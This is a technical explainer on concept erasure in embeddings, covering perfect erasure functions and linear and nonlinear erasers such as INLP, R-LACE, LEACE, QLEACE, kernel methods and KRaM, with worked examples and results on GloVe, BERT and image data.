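The synthetic experiments satisfied all three assumptions. The researchers created a finite set of three-dimensional vectors for each of two groups and drew 10,000 samples per group. They estimated leakage by training a classifier to predict the group from Z, and utility by training another to identify the original vector. Both estimates are lower bounds on mutual information, because a better classifier might extract more information. When the groups had matching probabilities, perfect erasure functions reached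 the limit with no measured leakage. When the probabilities differed, they still erased the group but fell short of the limit, and Bayesian optimization helped slightly.

The other methods failed in different ways. LEACE, INLP (an older linear eraser) and DCA (which optimizes the privacy funnel directly) kept much of the information but leaked the concept. The nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but squeezed the vectors into a small region, which made them hard to tell apart.

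The researchers also tested real embeddings, erasing gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* embeddings of online comments in the Jigsaw dataset. They now measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors. In both cases, perfect erasure functions leaked less than the other methods and had about the same utility as FaRM, KRaM and DCA. So the large advantage in utility over nonlinear methods in the synthetic tests did not carry over to real embeddings. Erasing religion also made predictions of how toxic each comment was depend less on religion, with only a small increase in error.

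The guarantee of zero leakage also does not carry over to real embeddings, because their probabilities are unknown. The researchers estimated them with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each sample and adds the bumps up. This works poorly for vectors as long as OpenAI's. The algorithm also takes a complete labelled set of embeddings and returns erased versions of only those embeddings. It cannot erase a new vector, because the matching has no entry for it.

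### The concept-independent part

The eraser ought to keep the concept-independent part U, which is profession in the four-point example. Simai and colleagues define U through a model of how embeddings arise:

X = f(U, C), with U independent of C.

Simai and colleagues assume that an embedding X equals f(U, C), where C is the concept, U is unobserved, and f is unknown but injective, so two different combinations of U and C never give the same embedding. With C fixed, each value of U corresponds to exactly one embedding, so H(X | C) = H(U). They prove that any deterministic Z reaches this limit if it is independent of C and if Z and C together determine X. Their eraser, a conditional autoencoder, is designed to produce a Z with these two properties.

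In this model, f is injective, so an embedding determines its concept value and the groups are disjoint. U has the same distribution in every group, so the embedding probabilities within each group must be the same up to reordering. These are the same conditions under which a deterministic perfect erasure function reaches the limit. The population with 90 percent nurses among the women and 50 percent among the men doesn't fit the model.

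Without injectivity, a suitable U always exists. This is the functional representation lemma. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, state it as follows, in the notation used here: for any X and C, there is a U independent of C such that X is a function of U and C. They also give a construction for discrete data, which works like a race:

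1. Draw an independent random number for every possible embedding x, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. This list of numbers is U.
2. For a person in group c, divide each number by p(x | c), the probability of that embedding in the group. The result is the embedding's finishing time.
3. Let X be the embedding that finishes first.

Embeddings that are more probable in the group have shorter finishing times on average, and each embedding x has the shortest time with probability exactly p(x | c). The same list works for every group, and drawing it doesn't require knowing C.

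A more intuitive version of U lists the embedding a person would have under each concept value, such as one for "man" and one for "woman". Coban and colleagues show that some U of this kind keeps as much information about X as any other U. Li (2020) points out in *Efficient Approximate Minimum Entropy Coupling of Multiple Probability Distributions* that the list is a coupling of the groups' distributions, so the U with the lowest entropy is again a minimum-entropy coupling.

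In the lemma, U can depend on X, C and extra randomness, whereas an eraser usually has access only to X. This makes no difference if the groups are disjoint, because X then determines C. If they overlap, U keeps H(X | C) − I(C; U | X) bits about X, where the subtracted term is the information U would add about C for someone who already has X. Li and El Gamal prove that some U keeps this loss below log₂(I(X; C) + 1) + 4 bits. For a two-valued concept that is at most 5 bits, which is too loose a bound to be informative in the small examples but is a small loss for an embedding with thousands of bits of entropy.

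### When the useful content is correlated with the concept

The lemma guarantees that some independent U exists, but U need not be a variable that anyone cares about. In the population with unequal shares of nurses, profession is correlated with gender, so U cannot be profession. The eraser with three outputs gives a different U. Everyone at z₁ is a nurse and everyone at z₃ is a surgeon, but z₂ mixes male surgeons with female nurses. A classifier given only Z can predict profession with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for always answering "nurse" and 100 percent from X. The eraser with two outputs keeps 0.55 bits about X instead of 0.73 but also allows 80 percent accuracy, so the additional information does not improve the best prediction of profession.

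Simai and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate their assumption of independence, and they simulated what happens. U consisted of three independent Gaussian numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂. They computed a score,

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) · noise,

and divided it at its quartiles to get a concept with four equally common values. At α = 0 the concept was independent of U, and at α = 1 it was a function of U₀. A fixed random function turned U and C into embeddings of 16 numbers. The researchers fitted a new eraser for each of nine values of α, using 6,000 examples each time.

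For every α, a neural network predicted the concept from Z with about 25 percent accuracy, which is chance. U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly predictable from Z. Predictions of U₀ gradually worsened as α rose, though most of the information about it survived up to α = 0.5. The eraser lost the content that was correlated with the concept and kept the rest. The test favoured the eraser because the 16 numbers included an exact copy of U, which an eraser could pick out more easily than the tangled content of a language model's embedding.

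### Several different answers to "everything except the concept"

An eraser can reach the information limit without making U available to a user, even when U is independent of C. Suppose U and C are independent fair bits, and X records both. Their exclusive or, written U XOR C, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| U | C | U XOR C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
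| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An eraser could output Z = U XOR C. For either value of C, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is independent of the concept. Z and C together determine U, and therefore X, so Z keeps 1 bit of information about X, the most any perfect eraser can keep. But Z is also independent of U. If the later task is to predict Y = U, a classifier that sees only Z does no better than chance, whereas the eraser Z = U would allow perfect accuracy. Reaching the limit therefore does not guarantee that Z is useful for an unseen task.

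The XOR eraser, with nurse coded as 0 and surgeon as 1, gives male nurses and female surgeons one output, and male surgeons and female nurses the other. This is a perfect erasure function because nurses and surgeons are equally probable within each gender.

The number of such choices grows quickly with the number of embeddings. For example, a sample might contain four men and four women, each with a distinct embedding, with two nurses and two surgeons in each group. The men can be paired with the women in 24 ways, all of which erase gender perfectly and keep 2 of the 3 bits. Four of these pairings join nurses with nurses and surgeons with surgeons, so profession survives completely. Another four join every nurse with a surgeon, which erases profession too. The other 16 allow a classifier to predict profession with 75 percent accuracy. In a large sample where every embedding occurs once and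 the groups are the same size, every pairing reaches the limit, but only a tiny share of pairings join people with similar biographies.

Simai and colleagues exclude this ambiguity in one theorem by assuming that no relabelling of U's values leaves its distribution unchanged. A discrete U satisfies this if all its values have different probabilities. Fair bits violate the assumption. If U were instead 1 with probability 0.6, then U XOR C would be 1 for 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, so it would leak the concept.

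But small differences in probability give little protection. If U is 1 with probability 0.51, U XOR C leaks only roughly 0.0003 bits about C, and the best possible probe predicts C with 51 percent accuracy. A test on a few thousand examples could easily miss this leak. The assumption also doesn't help once the eraser may use randomness. If U's two values have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the two groups are equally common, the recipe that pairs a real embedding with a random one from the other group still reaches the limit of 0.97 bits about X, but it reveals only 0.49 bits about U to someone who does not know C.

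## How can a concept be hidden from every linear classifier?

Perfect erasure depends on the probability of every embedding, which nobody knows for real data. Linear guardedness, which means hiding the concept only from linear classifiers, is a weaker aim. It depends only on averages, and an exact formula achieves it. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers proved in 2023 that an eraser has to give every concept group the same average embedding to hide the concept from all such classifiers. Some of their earlier methods removed hundreds of directions where one was enough.

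Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both measured from their overall averages, and half the people are women. The women average (1, 0) and the men average (−1, 0), so the group means differ by (2, 0). Across the whole population, each coordinate has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The group averages differ only in x₁, but x₂ helps to predict x₁.

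### Removing one direction

The simplest eraser removes a single direction. If u is a vector of length 1, then

Z = X − u(uᵀX)

removes the component of X along u and leaves the rest alone. This is an orthogonal projection, which moves every embedding to the nearest point that has no component along u.

The difficulty is choosing u. Bolukbasi and colleagues derived their gender directions from pairs of words such as "she" and "he". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tested such directions on GloVe word embeddings. They used the 7,500 words at each end of the line from "she" to "he" as labelled data. After they removed ten directions based on hand-picked pairs, a linear classifier still predicted a word's gender label with 80.7 percent accuracy. Removing ten directions learned from the labels reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent.

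### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues learned their directions with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a weight vector w is the set of embeddings x with wᵀx = 0, all of which get the same score from the classifier. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict C from the current embeddings, and call its weight vector w.
2. Project every embedding onto the nullspace of w, so that this classifier becomes useless.
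3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

The result is one projection matrix that removes all the directions found along the way. For a two-valued concept, each round costs one dimension.

On the GloVe words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on the 768-number BERT embeddings of the biographies, and accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognized their profession also fell, from 0.184 to 0.095. This run was not task-blind, because each round trained its classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

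INLP needs many rounds because the best direction for predicting a concept is usually not the best one to remove. In the two-coordinate example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). It subtracts some of x₂ because x₂ predicts variation in x₁ that is unrelated to gender. INLP removes the direction (2, −1) and keeps (1, 2), along which the group means still differ by 2/√5, or about 0.89. The next round removes that direction too, and nothing is left. Removing (1, 0) instead would have made the group means equal in one round and kept x₂.

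Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove the general version for linear regression. Here Σ_XX is the embedding's covariance matrix, and Σ_XC again holds the embedding's covariances with the concept. The weights that best predict the concept are Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XC, but the direction to remove is Σ_XC.

### A game between predictor and eraser

The same paper introduces R-LACE, which searches for the direction to remove by treating erasure as a game. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to make its loss small. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions and makes the loss large:

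min over θ, max over P: Σᵢ loss(cᵢ, θᵀP xᵢ).

With squared error, the exact solution to the game is to remove Σ_XC. For logistic loss, the usual choice in classification, the researchers found no formula and used gradient steps. These steps are difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows the averages too, which gives a larger set called the Fantope. It alternates between gradient steps for the predictor and the eraser, each time moving P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

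Ravfogel and colleagues compared the methods on BERT embeddings of the biographies, after compressing each embedding to 300 numbers. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
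| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

The 2020 paper concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but R-LACE hid it from linear classifiers by removing a single direction, which barely reduced the accuracy of predicting profession.

The researchers also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of CelebA photographs, where its effect is visible. Erasing "glasses" put a smudge resembling sunglasses on every face. A linear eraser only has to make the groups alike, which it can do without removing the concept from the data.

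R-LACE requires the user to choose k, and its gradient steps are not guaranteed to reach the best projection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of R-LACE's game, because INLP alternates complete rounds of fitting and projecting, while R-LACE takes small steps.

### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* explains why one direction was enough. Let a linear predictor give the score b + wᵀZ, and let the loss be convex in the score, as squared error and logistic loss are. For a two-valued concept with P(C = 1) = p, where p is neither 0 nor 1, these statements are equivalent:

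- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- Both groups have the same mean, E[Z | C = 1] = E[Z | C = 0].
- Cov(Z, C) = 0.

The last two are equivalent because

Cov(Z, C) = p(1 − p)(E[Z | C = 1] − E[Z | C = 0]).

Now suppose the means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each group, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the group's average score:

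E[loss(b + wᵀZ, C)] ≥ E[loss(b + wᵀE[Z | C], C)] = E[loss(b + wᵀE[Z], C)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives everybody the same score, b + wᵀE[Z], so every linear predictor does no better than some constant predictor.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant, and take logistic loss. The best constant assigns everyone the probability p. If we start from this constant and let the weights w move away from zero, the expected loss changes at the rate

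E[(p − C)Z] = pE[Z] − E[CZ] = −Cov(Z, C).

The covariance must be zero, because otherwise a small step in w would lower the loss and the constant would not be the best predictor.

The proof extends to concepts with more values, where every group must have the same mean as the whole population. Any linear score then has the same average in every group, which fairness research calls statistical parity. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) had earlier defined guardedness as a limit on how much information a given family of predictors can extract. The theorem reduces the linear case of that definition to checking whether the group means are equal.

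The theorem covers the losses used to train classifiers, but it does not cover accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose three quarters of the women have z = −1 and the rest have z = 3, while three quarters of the men have z = 1 and the rest have z = −3. Both groups average zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, yet the rule "woman if z is negative" is right 75 percent of the time. Training with logistic loss would not find this rule, because its best solution here is a constant prediction, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold would find it.

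### Spectral removal

If an eraser has the form Z = PX + b, then Cov(Z, C) = PΣ_XC, so the concept is linearly guarded exactly when P maps every column of Σ_XC to zero. Two methods from 2022 already met this condition, though their inventors had not proved it.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposes spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL applies a singular value decomposition to Σ_XC to find the direction in the embedding that covaries most with the labels, then the next strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. It then removes the top k directions with an orthogonal projection. The rule for choosing k stops when the remaining covariance is small compared with the largest, but guardedness requires removing every direction with nonzero covariance.

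The other is Mean Projection, which removes the difference between two group means and is equivalent to SAL for a single binary label. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours.

SAL needs no training loop, so it fitted the BERT biographies in 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes. Accuracy on profession fell from 80 to 78 percent with SAL and to 69 percent with INLP, though INLP narrowed the gap between men and women slightly more. SAL also worked better when labels were scarce. When Shao and colleagues provided race labels for only 5,000 of 100,000 tweets, sentiment accuracy stayed at 71–76 percent after SAL but dropped to 57–59 percent after INLP.

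One result seems to contradict the theorem. On GloVe embeddings, removing one direction with SAL left gender accuracy at 100 percent, and removing a second lowered it to 50.2 percent. This is probably because SAL's formula assumes the embeddings average zero. If they do not, the strongest direction mostly reflects the overall average, and the second reflects the difference between the groups.

### The smallest change that works

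SAL removes the right directions but moves the embeddings further than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses P and b to minimize

E‖PX + b − X‖², subject to PΣ_XC = 0.

The best b leaves the overall average μ unchanged. To find P, we first whiten the embeddings, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The whitening matrix is W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where the plus again marks a pseudoinverse, and the whitened embedding is X̃ = W(X − μ).

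Apart from the shift, any linear eraser multiplies X̃ by some matrix A, and leaving the embeddings unchanged corresponds to A = W⁺. Since the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the expected squared change is a sum over matrix entries:

E‖AX̃ − W⁺X̃‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − W⁺ᵢⱼ)².

The constraint becomes AWΣ_XC = 0, so every row of A must be orthogonal to every column of WΣ_XC. We get the closest such matrix by taking each row of W⁺ and projecting it orthogonally. If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XC, then A = W⁺(I − Q), and the eraser is

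Z = X − W⁺QW(X − μ).

In words, LEACE whitens the embedding, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result.

The rank of Q is the number of dimensions lost, and it equals the rank of Σ_XC. Erasing a concept with k values removes at most k − 1 dimensions (one for gender), because each person's k yes-or-no labels add up to 1 and the columns of Σ_XC therefore add up to zero.

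### The two-coordinate example

In the example, Σ_XC is (0.5, 0), so P must map the direction (1, 0) to zero. Z can therefore depend on x₂ but not on x₁. LEACE leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂. The slope is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, or 1/2, so the new first coordinate is the mean of x₁ plus half of x₂'s deviation from its mean. The expected squared change is the variance of x₁ left unexplained by this prediction, 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5. SAL deletes all variation in x₁, which gives an expected squared change of 2.

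| Eraser | Erased embedding | Expected squared change | Equal group means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | component along (1, 2) | 1.2 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | yes |
| SAL, Mean Projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | yes |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | yes |

LEACE is an oblique projection. Both SAL and LEACE move every point horizontally, parallel to the difference between the means, until it lands on a line. SAL uses the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is perpendicular to this direction. LEACE uses the tilted line x₁ = x₂/2, which runs closer to the middle of the cloud, so the points move less on average. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given line, but guardedness determines only the direction in which the points move, so we can choose a different line.

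We can also describe LEACE as a regression. Let g be the best linear prediction of the concept from the embedding. In the example, g is proportional to x₁ − x₂/2. LEACE regresses every coordinate on g and subtracts the prediction. Oracle LEACE uses the true label C instead of g, which would reduce the expected squared change in the example to 1.

### Experiments with LEACE

The original tests in *LEACE* used BERT embeddings of the biographies. LEACE was the only method that reduced a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. After erasure with LEACE, accuracy on profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between men and women in the rate of correct identifications fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent, but the gap grew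 back to 0.158. LEACE makes the average embeddings of men and women equal across the whole population, but not necessarily within a profession such as nursing, so a refitted classifier can still treat men and women in the same profession differently.

The saving in dimensions is clearer for concepts with more values. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label.

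The researchers then erased part of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models predicted text. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Given the same activations, LEACE and SAL discard the same directions. LEACE probably did less harm because it changed each vector only a little, so the later layers could still use it even though they had not been retrained.

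An oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can make vectors longer. In some layers, the vectors grew until the model's output broke down. Blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's fixed this. Any such blend still maps Σ_XC to zero, so the concept stays guarded.

In *MidSteer* (2026), Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues prove that removing the difference between two mean activations, a popular way to steer generative models, is equivalent to LEACE when the data are already white. They also extend the LEACE formula to swap one concept for another instead of erasing it.

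### Why the guarantee weakens on new data

The holder has to estimate Σ_XC from a labelled sample, and the guarantee is exact only for that sample. In tests on CelebA by He and colleagues, a linear probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one exactly half of the time on the images used for fitting, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear probes did so 53.8 to 55.4 percent of the time, depending on the image model.

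The leftover signal comes from sampling noise. Let δ be the true difference between the group means in whitened coordinates, and let δ̂ = δ + e be the estimate. The eraser removes the direction of δ̂. Since δ = δ̂ − e, all that remains of the true difference is the part of the error e at right angles to δ̂. With group sizes n₁ and n₀, its expected squared length is roughly

(d − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

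or about 4d/n for two groups of equal size. The remaining signal therefore grows with d/n, as He and colleagues found, and does not depend on how strong the original signal was, provided that it was well above the noise.

For embeddings of 768 numbers and 10,000 labelled examples, 4d/n is about 0.31, so the group means are still about 0.55 standard deviations apart along the worst direction. With the roughly 93,000 images in each CelebA fit, the distance drops to 0.18. If scores are normally distributed, the best linear attacker would then rank about 55 percent of pairs correctly, which is close to what He and colleagues observed. The match is rough because most CelebA attributes are unevenly split and a real attacker must estimate the direction from data. Rare concepts are harder to erase because the smaller group dominates the sum. If only 100 people in the sample have the attribute, the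 squared distance can reach about 7.7.

Errors in the whitening matrix W matter less because PΣ_XC is zero for any invertible W. A poor estimate of Σ_XX makes the edit larger than necessary but does not expose the concept. Someone releasing a single finished batch with concept labels for every embedding can avoid the problem for linear probes on the batch as a whole by fitting the eraser on exactly those embeddings.

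### Numerical and vector-valued concepts

The formula for LEACE works unchanged if C is a number, such as age or income. The narrower guarantee in this case is that no linear regression on Z predicts C with lower squared error than a constant guess. C can also be a vector of several numbers or labels, and the eraser then removes as many dimensions as Σ_XC has independent columns.

This becomes destructive when the concept vector is long. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the concept is itself an embedding, computed from features that medical experts selected. In their example, X contains four independent factors. The expert embedding contains one of them exactly, a noisy copy of another (correlation 0.7), and noisy copies of the last two (correlation 0.3). Because Σ_XC has full rank, LEACE deletes all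 four factors. But a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to only 9 percent of a factor's variance, and Oracle LEACE, which subtracts a regression on the expert embedding, would keep the other 91 percent.

Tello Ayala and colleagues instead remove only directions whose correlation with the expert embedding exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, their method removes the two strongly shared factors and leaves the two weakly shared ones intact, but it no longer ensures linear guardedness. This suits their purpose of finding out what a model has learned beyond the experts' features, but would not suit someone who has to hide those features.

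### Is the smallest change the most useful one?

No one can maximize accuracy on an unknown task, so LEACE minimizes the change to the embedding instead. One argument for this is that the same eraser minimizes the expected squared change in every linear score aᵀX, whatever the weights a, because the derivation solves for each row of A separately. If a user has a linear model and does not retrain it, no other affine eraser that guards the concept would change its scores less on average, and the holder doesn't need to know the model. Small edits are also a sensible aim for search, although LEACE does not directly minimize the change in distances between vectors.

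The argument is much weaker once users retrain. In the example, SAL produces (0, x₂) and LEACE produces (x₂/2, x₂). Each can be converted into the other, so they contain the same information, even though one required a larger change. The same holds whenever two linear erasers discard the same directions and nothing else. A linear model retrained to its optimum without regularization (the penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions from either eraser's output. He and colleagues point out that this applies even to SPLINCE, an eraser that uses task labels, when the concept has two values.

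Squared change also measures variance, which is different from usefulness. A direction with little variance may carry the only signal for some rare diagnosis, and losing it would barely increase the average squared change. LEACE removes a share r² of a linear score's variance, where r is the score's correlation with g, the best linear prediction of the concept. Scores uncorrelated with g are therefore unchanged, and g itself becomes constant. When He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings, a linear probe's success at ranking images by signs of a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the best linear evidence for a chest tube was also evidence for a collapsed lung.

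## How can a concept be hidden from nonlinear classifiers?

LEACE makes the group averages equal, which prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Suppose each embedding is a single number x, with half of group 0 at −1, the other half at +1, and all of group 1 at 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A nonlinear classifier can still tell the groups apart using x², which is 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1.

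Real embeddings have the same problem. After Shao and colleagues removed up to 30 directions from GloVe word embeddings with SAL, nonlinear classifiers could still predict a word's gender label. Stopping every classifier takes full independence, which means that the groups have the same distribution:

P(Z | C = 0) = P(Z | C = 1).

Comparing a few averages cannot confirm that a concept is hidden from nonlinear classifiers, so nonlinear erasers rely on proxy measures computable from a sample. They differ in which proxy they use and in how they avoid deleting all the information in the embeddings.

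### Kernels

A classifier that uses x² is still linear if it receives x² as an extra coordinate. A feature map φ adds such coordinates. For a single number, one choice is φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). The dot product of two feature vectors is then

φ(x)·φ(y) = 1 + 2xy + x²y² = (1 + xy)²,

so we can compute it directly from x and y. A function like (1 + xy)², which measures how similar two inputs are and equals a dot product of their features, is a kernel. The shortcut matters for long vectors. An embedding of 768 numbers has 296,065 features of this kind, but the kernel needs only the dot product of the two original vectors.

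The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

It equals 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. It corresponds to infinitely many features, so a computer cannot list them all.

### Why erasing in one kernel space fails

An obvious idea is to apply a linear eraser to φ(X) instead of X. Shao and colleagues did this with SAL and called the result kSAL. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses R-LACE's game between a predictor and an eraser instead.

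kSAL works with two tables of kernel values for all pairs of examples, one for the embeddings and one for the concept labels. The top eigenvectors of their product identify the directions in feature space that covary most with the concept, and kSAL removes those directions. Before erasure, classifiers with linear, quadratic and Gaussian kernels predicted gender from the GloVe embeddings with 100, 99.9 and 95.7 percent accuracy. After kSAL removed two directions from the matching feature space, they scored 50.2, 44.5 and 50.2 percent. The tables grow with the square of the number of examples, and 15,000 of them kept a processor busy for about five hours.

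The one-dimensional example shows why it is not enough to hide the concept from classifiers that use the same kernel as the eraser. The feature vectors are (1, ±√2, 1) in group 0 and (1, 0, 0) in group 1. The group means differ only in the last coordinate, so a linear eraser deletes it. The second coordinate, √2·x, remains, and squaring it identifies the group. Erasure in a feature space hides the concept only from linear classifiers in that space, and an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to the erased features. Akbari and colleagues raise this objection to both methods and add that such erasure would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

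Turning erased features back into an embedding is also hard. For x = 1, the erased feature vector is (1, √2, 0), but no number x satisfies both √2·x = √2 and x² = 0. kSAL avoids the problem by releasing transformed features, which have nearly as many coordinates as there are training examples. Ravfogel and colleagues instead train a neural network to output an ordinary embedding whose features are close to the erased ones.

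They tested the result on GloVe. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with exactly the same kernel predicted gender with 59 percent accuracy on average, but one with different polynomial settings reached 98 percent. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever kernel had been used for erasure, and combining several kernels did not help. In a separate test on BERT biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 76.9 to 74.2 percent after erasure. That small drop is weak evidence of how much accuracy full erasure would lose, since most of the gender information in GloVe had survived the method.

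### Matching means and covariances

LEACE equalizes the group means, and a natural next step is to equalize the covariance matrices too. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove that if every group has the same moments up to order N (the averages of products of up to N coordinates), no polynomial predictor of degree N can beat the best constant guess on a convex loss. For the usual classification loss, the converse also holds. N = 1 gives the theorem from *LEACE*, and N = 2 requires equal means and covariance matrices.

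Their eraser, QLEACE, moves each group c with its own map:

Z = m̄ + A_c(X − m_c), where A_c = Σ_c^(−½) (Σ_c^½ Σ̄ Σ_c^½)^½ Σ_c^(−½).

Here m_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance matrix of the group, and m̄ is the overall mean. The shared covariance matrix Σ̄ is the one that minimizes the expected squared change. It belongs to the Gaussian barycentre, a kind of average of Gaussian distributions that have the groups' means and covariances, and it solves

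Σ̄ = Σ p(c) (Σ̄^½ Σ_c Σ̄^½)^½,

where the sum runs over the groups.

For a single number, the shared standard deviation is the average of the groups' standard deviations. In an earlier example, two women had x = −2 and x = 2, and two men had x = −1 and x = 1. The standard deviations are 2 and 1, so the shared value is 1.5. QLEACE multiplies the women's values by 0.75 and the men's by 1.5. Everyone is then at −1.5 or 1.5, and Z contains no information about gender. The method does not work on the example where everyone in group 1 is at 0, because that group has no variance to scale up.

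Erasure was complete for the men and women because their distributions had the same shape. Suppose instead that group 0 has half its points at −1 and half at 1, while group 1 has half its points at 0, a quarter at −√2 and a quarter at √2. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so QLEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value of x still identifies the group.

Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs the concept label of every embedding it changes, and using the label can add information about it to the embedding. Quirke and Belrose worked with images, whose pixel values all lie in the same range and so fill a box. QLEACE turns this box into a different slanted box for each class, and a flexible network can learn to tell the boxes apart. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring.

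The area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data measures how hard the classes are to learn, with a larger area meaning harder. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area for a simple feedforward network rose from 7.14 to 8.49 after LEACE and to 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt, a more sophisticated image network, it fell from 5.09 to 1.67 after QLEACE, so the erasure made the classes much easier for that network to learn.

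A label-free variant cannot backfire in this way. It applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the groups' covariance matrices differ most from their average. However, it leaves part of the quadratic signal, and ConvNeXt learned the classes about as easily from the edited images as from the unedited ones (4.92 against 5.09). Quirke and Belrose were studying how networks learn rather than how to protect embeddings, and they advise caution with all of their quadratic erasers.

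### Spreading each group through the same volume

FaRM and KRaM use a neural network as the eraser and train it to scatter the members of each group. Both build on the rate-distortion function from the theory of lossy compression:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ).

Here Z is a matrix whose n rows are the erased embeddings, each with d numbers. For Gaussian vectors, R(Z) measures how many bits it takes to store them with an error of at most ε. Scattered vectors take more bits than clustered ones, so R(Z) serves as a measure of volume.

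FaRM, the earlier method, handles only concepts with distinct categories. KRaM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, adds a table K of similarities between concept labels:

R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ ⊙ K),

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. For a categorical concept, K is 1 for two examples with the same label and 0 otherwise. The zeros remove every comparison between groups, so R(Z | K) is the sum of the groups' separate volumes. KRaM trains the network to maximize

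R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|, with b = R(X).

The second term keeps the total volume near its original value, so the groups have to overlap as they grow. Without it, the network could enlarge each group by expanding the whole space, and a curved boundary might still separate the groups. In a synthetic experiment, maximizing R(Z | K) alone increased the total volume. Shrinking the total volume would hide the concept by pushing all the embeddings together, but it would also destroy their other information.

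A small example has two women and two men, each with an embedding of two numbers, and d/nε² equal to 1. If both women are at (1, 0) and both men are at (0, 1), the total volume and the sum of the group volumes are both 1.58 bits. If one woman and one man are at each point, the total is still 1.58 bits, but the sum rises to 2 bits. The second arrangement, which hides gender, therefore scores better under KRaM's objective.

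A high score does not guarantee erasure. For categorical concepts, the score depends only on each group's second-order moments. If the women are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the men at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the volumes are again 1.58 and 2 bits. But the two coordinates add up to 1 for each woman and −1 for each man, so even a linear classifier can tell the groups apart. The evidence that KRaM erases concepts therefore has to come from experiments.

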